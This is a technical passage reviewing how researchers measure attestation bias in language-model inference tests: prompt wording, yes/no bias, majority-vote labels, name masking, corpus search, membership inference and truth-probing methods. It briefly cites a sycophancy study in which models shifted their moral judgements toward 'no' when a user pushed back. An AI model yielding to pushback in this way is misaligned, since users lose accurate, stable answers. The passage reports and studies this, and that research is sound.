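Attestation studies also depend on the model's answer to an inference question, and wording can affect that too. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about inferences, such as whether someone who is probably going to be at a party might be there. Average accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 71.4% across five affirmative wordings, from "Is it true that" to "Does it follow that", but negated wordings lowered it far more. Individual models still strongly preferred one answer. Hasan and colleagues measure this by subtracting accuracy on questions where "no" is right from accuracy where "yes" is right, so a positive score means a preference for "yes". Scores ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these figures describe quick answers.

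A model can change its answers to individual items even when its average stays about the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and found that a model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of them. In the attestation question, "unknown" is probably the least stable label. Panahi and Kelleher (2026), in *When LLMs Annotate*, tested six models on natural language inference in Farsi with eight versions of the prompt, and "neutral", which plays a similar role, was the least stable label for every model.

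The choice of answer words can have a larger effect than the wording around them. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) took classification tasks on legal texts and replaced a choice between two named options with a yes/no question. In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o went from 1,265 such answers out of 3,394 to 2,145. Most of the models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, so they seem to have been biased towards the word itself. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

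The most extreme result comes from *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered each of 138 losses, using nine forms of the question. A model gave the same judgement on all nine forms in only 9 of 2,070 cases. Some forms were deliberately awkward, using negation or asking "do you disagree", but even without the four most disruptive forms, a model's judgements all matched in only a third of cases. Most models were small or had no training beyond pretraining, and many scenarios were borderline, so this is close to a worst case.

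Changing the order of the answers probably matters most for borderline items. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Reordering the answers moved the models' threshold for saying "AI" by 0.78 standard deviations on average, but changed their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart by only 0.16. If attestation works the same way, reordering the options will mainly relabel hypotheses that the model was nearly undecided about.

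A paraphrase can also change which question a model answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten models statements like "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believed X. The right answer is always yes, but the models often checked whether X was true instead. With the phrase "I vaguely remember", their accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones, while with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower for true claims. The order of the options didn't explain these differences. So "Is this true?" and "Do you believe this?" may not be interchangeable in an attestation prompt.

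### Separating the causes of answer bias

A model may answer "yes" too often because it favours the word itself, the answer listed first, or affirming things in general. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes using 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas. The trials varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels like A and B. The estimates run from −1 to +1.

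Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, so it nearly always leaned towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the ordinary yes/no test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42. Reordering the options or replacing the symbols wouldn't reveal a preference like Luna's, because it is a preference for the answer's meaning.

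Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found much smaller biases in ten frontier models. They asked the same moral question in two opposite ways and calculated

yes/no bias = P("yes" | asked if it was wrong) + P("yes" | asked if it was acceptable) − 1

A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so its bias is zero. Before a user pushed back, no model's bias was above 6.6 percentage points in either direction, but pushback could move it towards "no" by up to 26.4 points. The models had already answered earlier in the conversation, which probably kept their second answer close to the first. An attestation prompt has no earlier answer to do this, so Huang's larger figures may better indicate the risk.

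### The majority-vote check of 2023

McKenna and colleagues recognised that a model's labels might reflect quirks, such as sensitivity to particular words in the prompt. They reasoned that models trained independently on different text shouldn't share such quirks. So they replaced each model's labels with a majority vote of LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM and recalculated the scores on the consistent and adversarial subsets.

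| Model | Own labels: consistent / adversarial | Gap | Vote: consistent / adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 / 8.1 | 57.4 | 65.3 / 6.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 / 10.8 | 74.2 | 70.8 / 23.5 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 / 31.5 | 47.6 | 80.7 / 28.3 | 52.4 |

They conclude that the gaps are consistent between the two methods, and that attestation bias rather than idiosyncrasy explains them. All three models keep a large gap, which is good evidence that quirks of a single model don't fully explain the gaps. But GPT-3.5's gap shrinks by 26.9 points, more than a third.

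One possible reason is that some of GPT-3.5's original gap came from its own quirks. Another is that GPT-3.5 had memorised different things from the other two models, or labelled different statements true. It labelled far more of the hypotheses true than the vote did, so the vote may be a poor measure of what GPT-3.5 had memorised.

The proportion of entailments in each subset may also be responsible. With GPT-3.5's own labels, about 73% of the consistent items and 24% of the adversarial ones were entailments. With the vote, the shares were about 54% and 45%. Normalised AUC is zero for chance performance whatever the share, but a model that is better than chance and less than perfect still tends to score higher when entailments are common. For example, a model might rank 80% of entailments and 30% of non-entailments in its top group, in both subsets, and order the items within each group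 at random. With the first pair of shares, it would score about 49% on the consistent subset and 25% on the adversarial one. With the second pair, it would score 42% and 38%, so the gap would shrink from 24 points to 4 with no change in the model's ability.

McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in the items with placeholders. GPT-3.5's gap was then 48.3 points with its own labels and 20.7 with the vote, a fall of 27.6 points, which is almost the same as before. If the fall were due to facts that only GPT-3.5 remembered, it should have been much smaller without the names. Subset composition or a habit of response is a better explanation, assuming that the researchers kept the same subsets for both versions.

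The steady results for LLaMA and PaLM are also not fully independent of the models' own labels, because each model had one of the three votes. Any label that two models agreed on won the vote, so if LLaMA and PaLM usually agreed, their subsets would hardly have changed. A stricter test would leave out a model's own vote and report how often its labels differ from the vote of the others.

### Why a vote keeps shared errors

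Voting removes errors only if the models make them on different hypotheses. Suppose each of three models puts 20% of the hypotheses in the wrong group. If the errors are independent, at least two models are wrong on

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of them, so the vote halves the error rate. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same 10% of hypotheses, where all three go wrong together. The vote is then wrong on about 13%. Adding more models with the same shared errors could never bring that below 10%.

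Shared errors are common. On 4,264 finance items, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both consistently got wrong, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if the models failed independently. The models in the 2023 check also shared an attestation prompt in which "True" was always option A. If all three tended to choose A when unsure, the vote would have kept that error, however different their training texts were.

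### Random errors shrink the gap

Some labelling errors are unrelated to the inference answer, and their effect is easy to derive. Let T be the rate of "entailment" answers on hypotheses that really belong in the attested group, and N the rate on the rest. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of attested labels that are right, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of non-attested labels that are right. A label is right if it matches what it is supposed to measure, such as the answer the model would usually give across many forms of the question.

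If mislabelled hypotheses behave like the rest of the group they really belong to, the observed rates are mixtures:

attested rate = PPV × T + (1 − PPV) × N

non-attested rate = NPV × N + (1 − NPV) × T

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose the true rates in the two groups are T = 45% and N = 15%, and the labels that assign statements to those groups are correct 85% and 80% of the time (PPV = 0.85, NPV = 0.80). The observed rates are then 40.5% and 21%. The true gap of 30 points is multiplied by 0.85 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.65, so it appears as 19.5 points. Errors of this kind can hide a bias, but they can't create one or make it larger unless the labels are worse than random.

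The stability check gives a rough estimate of the factor. In the worked example above, merging "unknown" with "false" gives a kappa of 0.58. Both versions there label the same share of hypotheses true, so this kappa equals PPV + NPV − 1 with one version treated as the truth. If instead both versions make errors, equally often and independently, and label about the right share true, the factor for each is the square root of kappa, or 0.76. A 30-point gap would then appear as about 23 points. Mistakes that the model repeats in every version raise kappa without improving the labels, so the real factor may well be lower.

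### Errors common to both questions can enlarge it

The derivation fails if the same thing distorts both the label and the inference answer. Option A is the affirmative answer in both 2023 prompts. A model could tend to choose A on certain items, perhaps those with unfamiliar names, while its label has no connection with its inference answer on all other items.

| Items (of 1,000) | Label | "Entailment" answers |
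|---|---|---|
| 480 ordinary items | True | 96 (20%) |
| 320 ordinary items | False or unknown | 64 (20%) |
| 200 items on which the model is drawn to A | True | 200 (100%) |

The model answers "entailment" on 296 of the 680 attested items (43.5%) and on 20% of the non-attested items. AttBias is therefore 23.5 points, even though affirming a hypothesis has no effect on any inference answer. This gap appears only if the pull toward A affects the same items in both prompts. If the model chose A at random on a fifth of the items in each prompt independently, both groups' "entailment" rates would rise equally and there would be no gap.

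GPT-3.5 chose A about three quarters of the time on both the original inference items and the attestation questions, which could reflect a bias toward A. But it chose A only about 35% of the time on the random-premise items, so it can't have been answering A regardless of the content.

Reversing the options only in the attestation prompt would test for this error. In the example, the 200 affected items would get the label "false" and join the non-attested group, whose "entailment" rate would rise to 51%. AttBias would fall from +23.5 points to about −31. If the bias depended on affirming the hypothesis, AttBias would stay positive. Averaging the two results wouldn't cancel the error exactly, because the groups also change size, so a study should report both.

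Reversing the order of the options doesn't help if a model favours affirmative verdicts in general, as Huang found GPT-5.6-Luna does, because "true" and "entailment" are affirmative in any position. Huang's free-text method may do better. The models answered in their own words, without being given options, and a separate model recorded each decision. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the statements they both scored. For attestation, a model could write a sentence about whether ephedrine is used in medicine, and a second model could turn it into a label. The second model would need clear instructions for replies like "it was once common", because otherwise the label would partly depend on how that model interprets "unknown".

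## Checking the labels against training text

Even if a model always gives a statement the same label, that doesn't show the statement was in its training text. The statement may or may not occur there, and the model may or may not affirm it, so there are four combinations.

| | Model labels it true (attested) | Model labels it false or unknown (non-attested) |
|---|---|---|
| The statement or a paraphrase occurs in training text | Google bought YouTube | People use only 10% of their brains |
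| Neither occurs | Leibniz never bought petrol | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies |

These placements are guesses about a typical model, not results of a search. (The statement about Sloterdijk comes from McKenna and colleagues, who made it up as one that no model would have read. Models trained since 2023 may well have read it in their paper.)

The claim about brains is a common falsehood, like the earlier one about the Great Wall of China. Training might teach a model to reject some of what it reads partly because false claims tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators marked how certain each reported event was. Among the events with a definite status, 2.1% were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that tracks whether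 a page is discussing refuted claims can therefore predict the rest of the page better.

This doesn't protect a model from every falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory text tended to prefer correct answers to scattered errors, but they didn't filter out a single false rule that the text applied consistently. A model could therefore easily label a falsehood true if nobody had rebutted it.

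Models also fail to affirm truths that appear in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether OLMo, a model with public training data, recalls it correctly. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact that appears once in trillions of words. Other truths sound false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between favouring what is true and what sounds true, so the label for such a statement might depend on when training stopped.

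A model can infer that Leibniz never bought petrol from the fact that he died in 1716, even if that statement appears nowhere in its training text. It is hard to measure how often models make such inferences. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from models' answers to factual questions. Sentences whose subject and object never appeared near each other in Wikipedia were correct 24% of the time, compared with 81% for those whose subject and object did so at least 20 times. But models are trained on far more than Wikipedia, so some of the correct sentences in the first group probably repeat facts from other sources.

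### What counts as an occurrence

Sorting real statements into the rows of the table requires a rule for recognising paraphrases. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as occurring whenever its two entities appear in the same sentence. This rule catches most paraphrases, but it also catches sentences that deny the fact or connect the entities in some other way.

The rule is too coarse for the Levy/Holt dataset. The two statements in a pair have the same entities, so the rule would count either both or neither as occurring in the training text. Each pair would then supply one consistent and one adversarial item, so both subsets would have exactly 892 items whatever the training text contained.

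A stricter rule would have to check what each sentence claims, but even that wouldn't fully predict the labels. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked OLMo 2 whether statements were true or false and counted how often the names in them appeared in Dolma, its public training text. They chose relations that work in both directions, such as marriage, where "A is married to B" and "B is married to A" state the same fact.

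When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000 times, the 32-billion-parameter version recognised 64.7% of the marriages with the famous person named first, but 38.3% of the same marriages with the names reversed. When both names were common, the two rates were 65.1% and 66.0%. Searching the training text for a marriage would give the same result for both orders, but the model often labelled the two orders differently. All the statements were true, so the experiment doesn't show how readily the model would have accepted a false marriage.

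### Replacing the names

A researcher without access to the training text can change the hypotheses so that they are unlikely to be in it. McKenna and colleagues replaced the entities in both the premise and the hypothesis but kept the predicates. This doesn't change the correct answer, which depends only on the predicates. The replacements were either placeholders such as "location X" or random names of the same type as the originals, taken from the least common 5% or the most common 5% in a large collection of news.

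GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% with the original names to 55.3% with randomly chosen names that occur frequently. LLaMA's fell from 68.4% to 53.7% and PaLM's from 76.2% to 52.4%. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up what they have memorised.

Recall alone doesn't show whether a model got worse at inference or just gave the answer "entailment" less often. Half of the items are entailments, so the rate of wrong "entailment" answers follows from the published recall and precision:

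false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| Names in GPT-3.5's items | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 55.6% | 36.7 |
| Placeholders | 75.7% | 40.6% | 35.1 |
| Rare random names | 66.5% | 35.0% | 31.5 |
| Frequent random names | 55.3% | 25.1% | 30.2 |

The last column measures how well GPT-3.5 told entailments from non-entailments, and it changed far less than recall did. Mostly, the model answered "entailment" less often overall. This fits attestation bias well, since the original names made many hypotheses recognisably true and would have encouraged "entailment" answers whether or not they were right. PaLM, however, did lose some of its ability to tell the two apart, because with frequent names its recall fell by 23.8 points but its false-positive rate fell by only about 7.

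The effect was also much weaker on RTE-1, the dataset with longer sentences. With frequent names, GPT-3.5's recall fell by 16 points, but PaLM's by only 2 and LLaMA's by 1.

Frequent names lowered recall more than rare ones for all three models on Levy/Holt. McKenna and colleagues take this to mean that the more a model has read about an entity, the worse it is at new inferences about it. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Llama-3-8B's AUC (chance is 50%) was 66.9% with the original names, 61.8% with rare ones and 59.1% with frequent ones. After their counterfactual training, its scores with rare and frequent names were almost equal, at 71.3% and 71.0%. So the items with frequent names can't be much harder in themselves, and before this training the model was probably using what it knew about the names.

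That knowledge can be general rather than a memorised sentence. A model has learned enough about Helsinki to rate it an unlikely exporter of Granny Smith apples, but may have learned nothing about what Sloterdijk exports. The low rating could reduce the rate of "entailment" answers for Helsinki even though no training text discussed its apple trade.

Nearly all the attestation labels changed when the names did. With placeholders, GPT-3.5 labelled only two hypotheses true, instead of roughly 1,320, while LLaMA labelled 6.2% true and PaLM 3.9%. Cheng and colleagues report that 0.89% of hypotheses were attested after they swapped in new entities, as in "Elon Musk is a politician from Paris".

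These figures show that models don't label every hypothesis with a familiar predicate "true". They are weaker evidence that the original labels came from memorised text. A careful reader would answer "unknown" to "location X exports food Y" whether or not they remembered reading about rice exports. Most statements with random names are false, so a model using general knowledge would also label very few of them "true".

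### The gap that remains without the names

If the consistent and adversarial subsets differ only because a model has memorized facts about the named entities, replacing the names with placeholders should close the gap between them. McKenna and colleagues also tested this. They must have kept the subsets formed from the original labels, because GPT-3.5's labels for the masked hypotheses would have put nearly every non-entailment in the consistent subset and nearly every entailment in the adversarial one.

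Liu and colleagues used a similar test as a baseline for their inductive pipeline, replacing each entity with its type. The scores are normalised AUC.

| Study | Model | Gap with names | Masked: consistent / adversarial | Gap when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenna and colleagues | LLaMA-65B | 57.4 | 52.1 / 34.4 | 17.7 |
| McKenna and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 67.1 / 18.8 | 48.3 |
| McKenna and colleagues | PaLM-540B | 47.6 | 58.1 / 46.6 | 11.5 |
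| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0 | 69.4 / 0.5 | 68.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 70.3 / 2.4 | 67.8 |

Masking the names removed about three quarters of PaLM's gap, but only a third of GPT-3.5's and a sixth of the gaps in the later study. Liu and colleagues write that their type-only baseline excludes the effect of attestation bias. If so, something else causes a gap of about 68 points, and it may also cause most of the gap with names.

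A masked item keeps its predicates, the types of its entities and its correct answer. A model can't recognise India's rice exports in "location X exports food Y". If it still does better on the consistent items, the original labels must partly track something that masking leaves in place. The predicates are the obvious candidate, because hypotheses with general predicates such as "is used in" are more often true and more often entailed. The labels would then partly reflect how general a predicate is, even though the model answers "true" only when the statement contains a name.

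The most important of several rival explanations is that entailments are far more common among GPT-3.5's consistent items than among its adversarial ones. In the previous section's example, this difference alone produced a gap of 24 points. The imaginary model in that example would score about 40% on a balanced set, and GPT-3.5 scored 39.8% on the masked development items. So the mix of items could plausibly account for about half of GPT-3.5's remaining 48-point gap. If LLaMA's and PaLM's subsets were similarly unbalanced, it could account for all of their remaining gaps.

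It can't easily account for the results of Liu and colleagues. Llama-3-70B scored 35.1% on the full set of masked items but 2.4% on the adversarial subset. With no tendency to follow the labels, it should have scored well above 2.4%, so something in those items pushed it towards the wrong answers. However, the same groups seem to have been used for more than one model, so the original labels may not have been Llama-3-70B's own.

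Word frequency probably contributes, since general predicates tend to be common ones. But when McKenna and colleagues grouped the masked items by whether they followed the frequency pattern, GPT-3.5's scores differed by only 15.4 points between the two groups. Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points, though they measured it with counts from Google Books rather than from the training text.

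Masking may also leave some effects of memorisation in place, because a few predicates are distinctive enough to identify a story without its names, as in "person X was assassinated while watching a play at building Y". Most predicates in Levy/Holt are less distinctive, so this is unlikely to explain much.

A better experiment would hold the predicate fixed and vary the names. A researcher could pair "India exports rice" and "Iceland exports bananas" with premises that share an unrelated predicate, then repeat this with several hundred other predicates. If models answered "entailment" more often for the statements they affirmed, the predicates couldn't be the cause, though the plausibility of the statements still could be.

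### Perplexity, corpus search and membership inference

Three other measures are closer to the training text than a true-or-false question is, but each has its own blind spots.

| Measure | What a researcher needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model's token probabilities | How predictable the wording is | Whether the model read the statement or finds it predictable for other reasons |
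| Corpus search | The full training text | Matching words or names | Many paraphrases, and whether the model learned the fact |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and, ideally, a similar model for comparison | Traces of a particular document | Most documents that the model read only once |

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity, which McKenna and colleagues had considered using, with asking the model whether a statement is true. The study tested small open models of up to 14 billion parameters and measured how often each score ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. For English statements, perplexity did so 72% of the time. For the probability of the answer "True", the figure was 62%, or 74% when rescaled against the probability of "False".

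So for these models, perplexity separates truth from falsehood about as well as asking does. It is still a poor guide to what a model has read, because of its dependence on wording. Srey and colleagues reduce this dependence by scoring the same claim twice, once after text that introduces a factual statement and once after text that introduces a false one:

evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | not factual)

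Rare words lower both terms, so much of their effect cancels out. This score reached 78% in English. It is a better measure of whether the model treats a claim as true, which makes it less useful for checking whether the claim was in the training text.

Searching a model's training text addresses that question directly, but few developers publish it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds word-for-word matches in the model's full training data within seconds. Given the answer "ephedrine is used in medicine", it could find the same sentence in the training data but would miss "doctors once gave ephedrine to asthma patients". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments,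 which many documents shared, and the true source of longer pieces no longer ranked first.

A match doesn't show that the model learned anything from the matching text either. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the RedPajama models and counted how often the word sequences in questions and answers occurred there. The counts only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. The model's own probabilities predicted this better, and adding the counts usually improved the predictions only modestly.

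*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the same problem in a model's wrong answers. When the model got a question wrong, its developers couldn't tell from the answer whether the relevant page was missing from the training text or the model had failed to learn from it. They had to find useful pages through web search and then check whether the training text contained them.

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested it under unusually good conditions. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, but swapped in new documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They used the official version of the model, which had been trained on neither document of any pair,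 as a comparison.

Training on a document once made each of its tokens only about 2% more probable on average. Even with the official model for comparison, the main method detected just 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance. Repetition made detection much easier, and the main method detected most documents after the model had trained on them between four and eight times.

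A hypothesis is far shorter than a document. If the 2% applied to a hypothesis of seven tokens, the whole statement would become about 17% more probable, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences in probability between sentences. Training also raises the probability of similar text that the model wasn't trained on. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out became about 4% more probable per token because the model had been trained on other papers like them. This is a larger change than the extra effect of training on a particular paper once.

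No published study appears to have searched a model's training text for the hypotheses of an inference test and compared the results with the model's labels. Researchers could do this with OLMo by collecting its labels for the 1,784 Levy/Holt hypotheses, retrieving training passages that mention both entities, and having people mark whether each passage supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The most informative hypotheses would be those that OLMo labels true although no passage supports them. If OLMo wrongly answered "entailment" as often on these as on hypotheses it labels true that have plenty of support, attestation bias would not depend on whether the training text contained the statement.

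## Comparing the labels with a model's internal activations

A search of the training text can show which statements a model was trained on, but not whether the model treats them as true. Attestation labels are better evidence of that, but they also depend on the prompt. Some researchers therefore examine the model's calculations before it answers. As a model processes "ephedrine is used in medicine", each layer produces a list of up to several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from them.

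### How researchers train a probe

The training set consists of simple statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually those for the final full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. The probe learns a weight for each number and scores a new statement with the sum

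score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score counts as "true". The weights define what researchers call a truth direction in the space of activations. In the simplest version, the mean-difference probe, this direction is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

This procedure doesn't involve asking the model a question, so there is no answer to be biased towards option A or a cautious "unknown". Researchers therefore hope that a probe shows what a model represents, separately from what it outputs.

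A probe might instead find a pattern that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe, trained on statements about animals, ranked a true statement above a false one 50% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing. With the original weights, they did so 100% of the time. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned, but it may not have been truth. It could have been familiarity or plausibility, since a random network would carry no information about those either.

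### True, false and neither

A probe with two outputs has to call every statement true or false, even one about a drug the model has never come across. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, a paper accepted for the EMNLP 2026 conference, add a third output. They define the three categories by how strongly a model's retained information K supports a statement φ or its negation:

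- True: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False: P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ

The thresholds ζ and ξ can be any numbers above 0 and up to 1. If both are 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.9 counts as true for the model, and one with a probability of 0.6 counts as "neither". "Neither" can therefore cover mixed evidence as well as missing evidence, just as "unknown" can.

Ordinary probabilities for a statement and its negation must add up to one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject that assumption for what a model encodes, so their P is closer to an amount of evidence, which can be low for both the statement and its negation. The definitions describe what a probe ought to find. The experiments use labelled statements instead of estimating these probabilities or setting the two thresholds.

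| Dataset | Source of real facts | Statements | Share labelled "neither" | Example of a "neither" statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | GeoNames | 7,252 | 24% | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | DrugBank | 6,903 | 14% | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | WordsAPI | 8,500 | 41% | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

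About half of the statements in each dataset contain "not". The "neither" statements are about invented things, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad couldn't search the models' training text to find out which real facts were missing from it. A program counted how often each short run of letters follows another in real names, then generated new names with similar spelling patterns. Of 500 invented city names, 310 were absent from the GeoNames database, and a web search found no places with the same or nearly the same name for 219 of those. The researchers then randomly paired these cities with invented countries, and did much the same for drugs and diseases.

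### Finding the informative tokens

"The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia". A probe that reads only the full stop relies on the model to carry the information forward, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built one that looks for the informative tokens itself. They call it sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. Training the part that detects truth takes three steps:

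1. Treat each statement as a bag of tokens. Assume that every true statement has at least one token that signals truth and that the other statements have none, and fit a first classifier on that basis.
2. Use this classifier to score every token in the true statements. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, provided that they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia".
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier to separate those tokens from all the others.

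The researchers repeat this for falsehood and for "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A last stage, conformal prediction, decides when the probe should commit itself. For each possible label y, it calculates how badly the label fits:

misfit = (1 − (p(y) − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method compares each misfit with those of the correct labels in a separate calibration set, and keeps a label if more than 10% of the calibration misfits are at least as large as its own. If 30% of the calibration misfits are 0.25 or more but only 4% are 0.75 or more, the method keeps only "true". The probe abstains if the method keeps no label or more than one.

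On average, these sets of labels contain the correct one at least 90% of the time, as long as new statements resemble the calibration set. A label counts as correct if it matches the answer key. A probe that had learned nothing about the model would still meet the guarantee by keeping more labels in each set. The calibration therefore doesn't make the probe's output a measure of how strongly the model believes a statement.

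### How prompting and probes compared

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages below cover all 16 models. Except for sAwMIL, the probes use only the last token.

| Method | City | Medical | Word | Average on datasets not used for training |
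|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Two-way mean-difference probe | 0.68 | 0.55 | about 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Plain three-way probe | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

sAwMIL transferred best to new subjects, but most of its lead over the plain three-way probe comes from leaving out the statements on which it abstained. With every statement included, the lead is 0.02, and on the subjects used for training the plain probe is slightly ahead. sAwMIL has a much clearer advantage when nobody tells the probe which token to read. The plain probe's transfer score then falls to 0.34 and the mean-difference probe's to 0.03, far below prompting, while sAwMIL's stays about the same.

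Prompting did poorly partly because some models had trouble with the format. The researchers used a six-option multiple-choice question without solved examples. One option meant correct, one meant incorrect, two counted as "neither", and two were there to check that the model was following the instructions. The base version of Mistral-7B never gave a usable answer. The nine chat models did better, averaging 0.55, 0.35 and 0.16 on the three datasets, but still scored well below the three-way probes.

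The chat models also tended to overuse one answer. Here is how two of them labelled the medical statements:

| Kind of statement | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: true / false / neither | Mistral-7B-Instruct: true / false / neither |
|---|---|---|
| True | 54% / 46% / 0% | 47% / 4% / 49% |
| False | 7% / 93% / 0% | 7% / 9% / 85% |
| Invented | 13% / 86% / 1% | 3% / 0% / 97% |

When they didn't answer "true", Llama answered "false" and Mistral answered "neither". Most of the other models that gave usable answers were more like Llama. This is a reason for attestation studies to merge "unknown" with "false". After merging, the two models look much alike, and the difference between their "false" and "neither" labels seems to come more from how they respond to the options than from differences in their knowledge. Solved examples, which McKenna and colleagues include in their attestation prompts, might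 reduce the problem.

The two-way probes made a different kind of error on the invented statements. They could signal "neither" only when conformal prediction didn't settle on a single label, and it often wrongly settled on one. The mean-difference probe classified 79% of the invented city statements as true in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, but 79% of them as false in the base version of Gemma-7B. Another two-way probe, trained on the same labels, classified only 29% of them as false in Gemma-7B and 57% as neither. These results can't all describe what the models represent. The comparison with the three-way probes isn't quite fair, though, because only the three-way probes were trained on invented statements.

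### Whether "neither" means that a model doesn't know

sAwMIL recognised between 94% and 100% of the invented statements, depending on the model and the dataset. It called at most 4% of the real statements "neither" in any combination. Yet the real statements include many about obscure drugs and smaller cities, and a model with 3 billion parameters must be ignorant of a good number of them. If the probe had detected ignorance, it should have said "neither" more often. Some of that ignorance may appear as abstentions, which reached 35% for real medical statements in one model.

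The training labels probably explain this. A true statement that the model never learned is still labelled "true", so training penalises the probe for calling it "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for treating human labels as descriptions of what the model knows, but their own probe learns from such labels too. The easiest way for the probe to fit these labels is to detect that a name like "Staakess" is odd.

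The labels for invented statements are also debatable. There are about 200 countries, so a reader who took Staakess for a real but obscure city would think it unlikely to be in any particular one. By the study's own definitions, with thresholds of 0.8, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" would then be false and its negation true. However, people who mention a city's country usually get it right, which is a reason to think the statement more likely. A two-way probe that classified statements as this reader would should split the invented ones about evenly between true and false, because half of them contain "not". One two-way probe classified 48% of the invented word definitions as true and 49% as false in Qwen-2.5-14B. Guessing could produce the same split, but separate results for statements with and without "not" would show which explanation is right.

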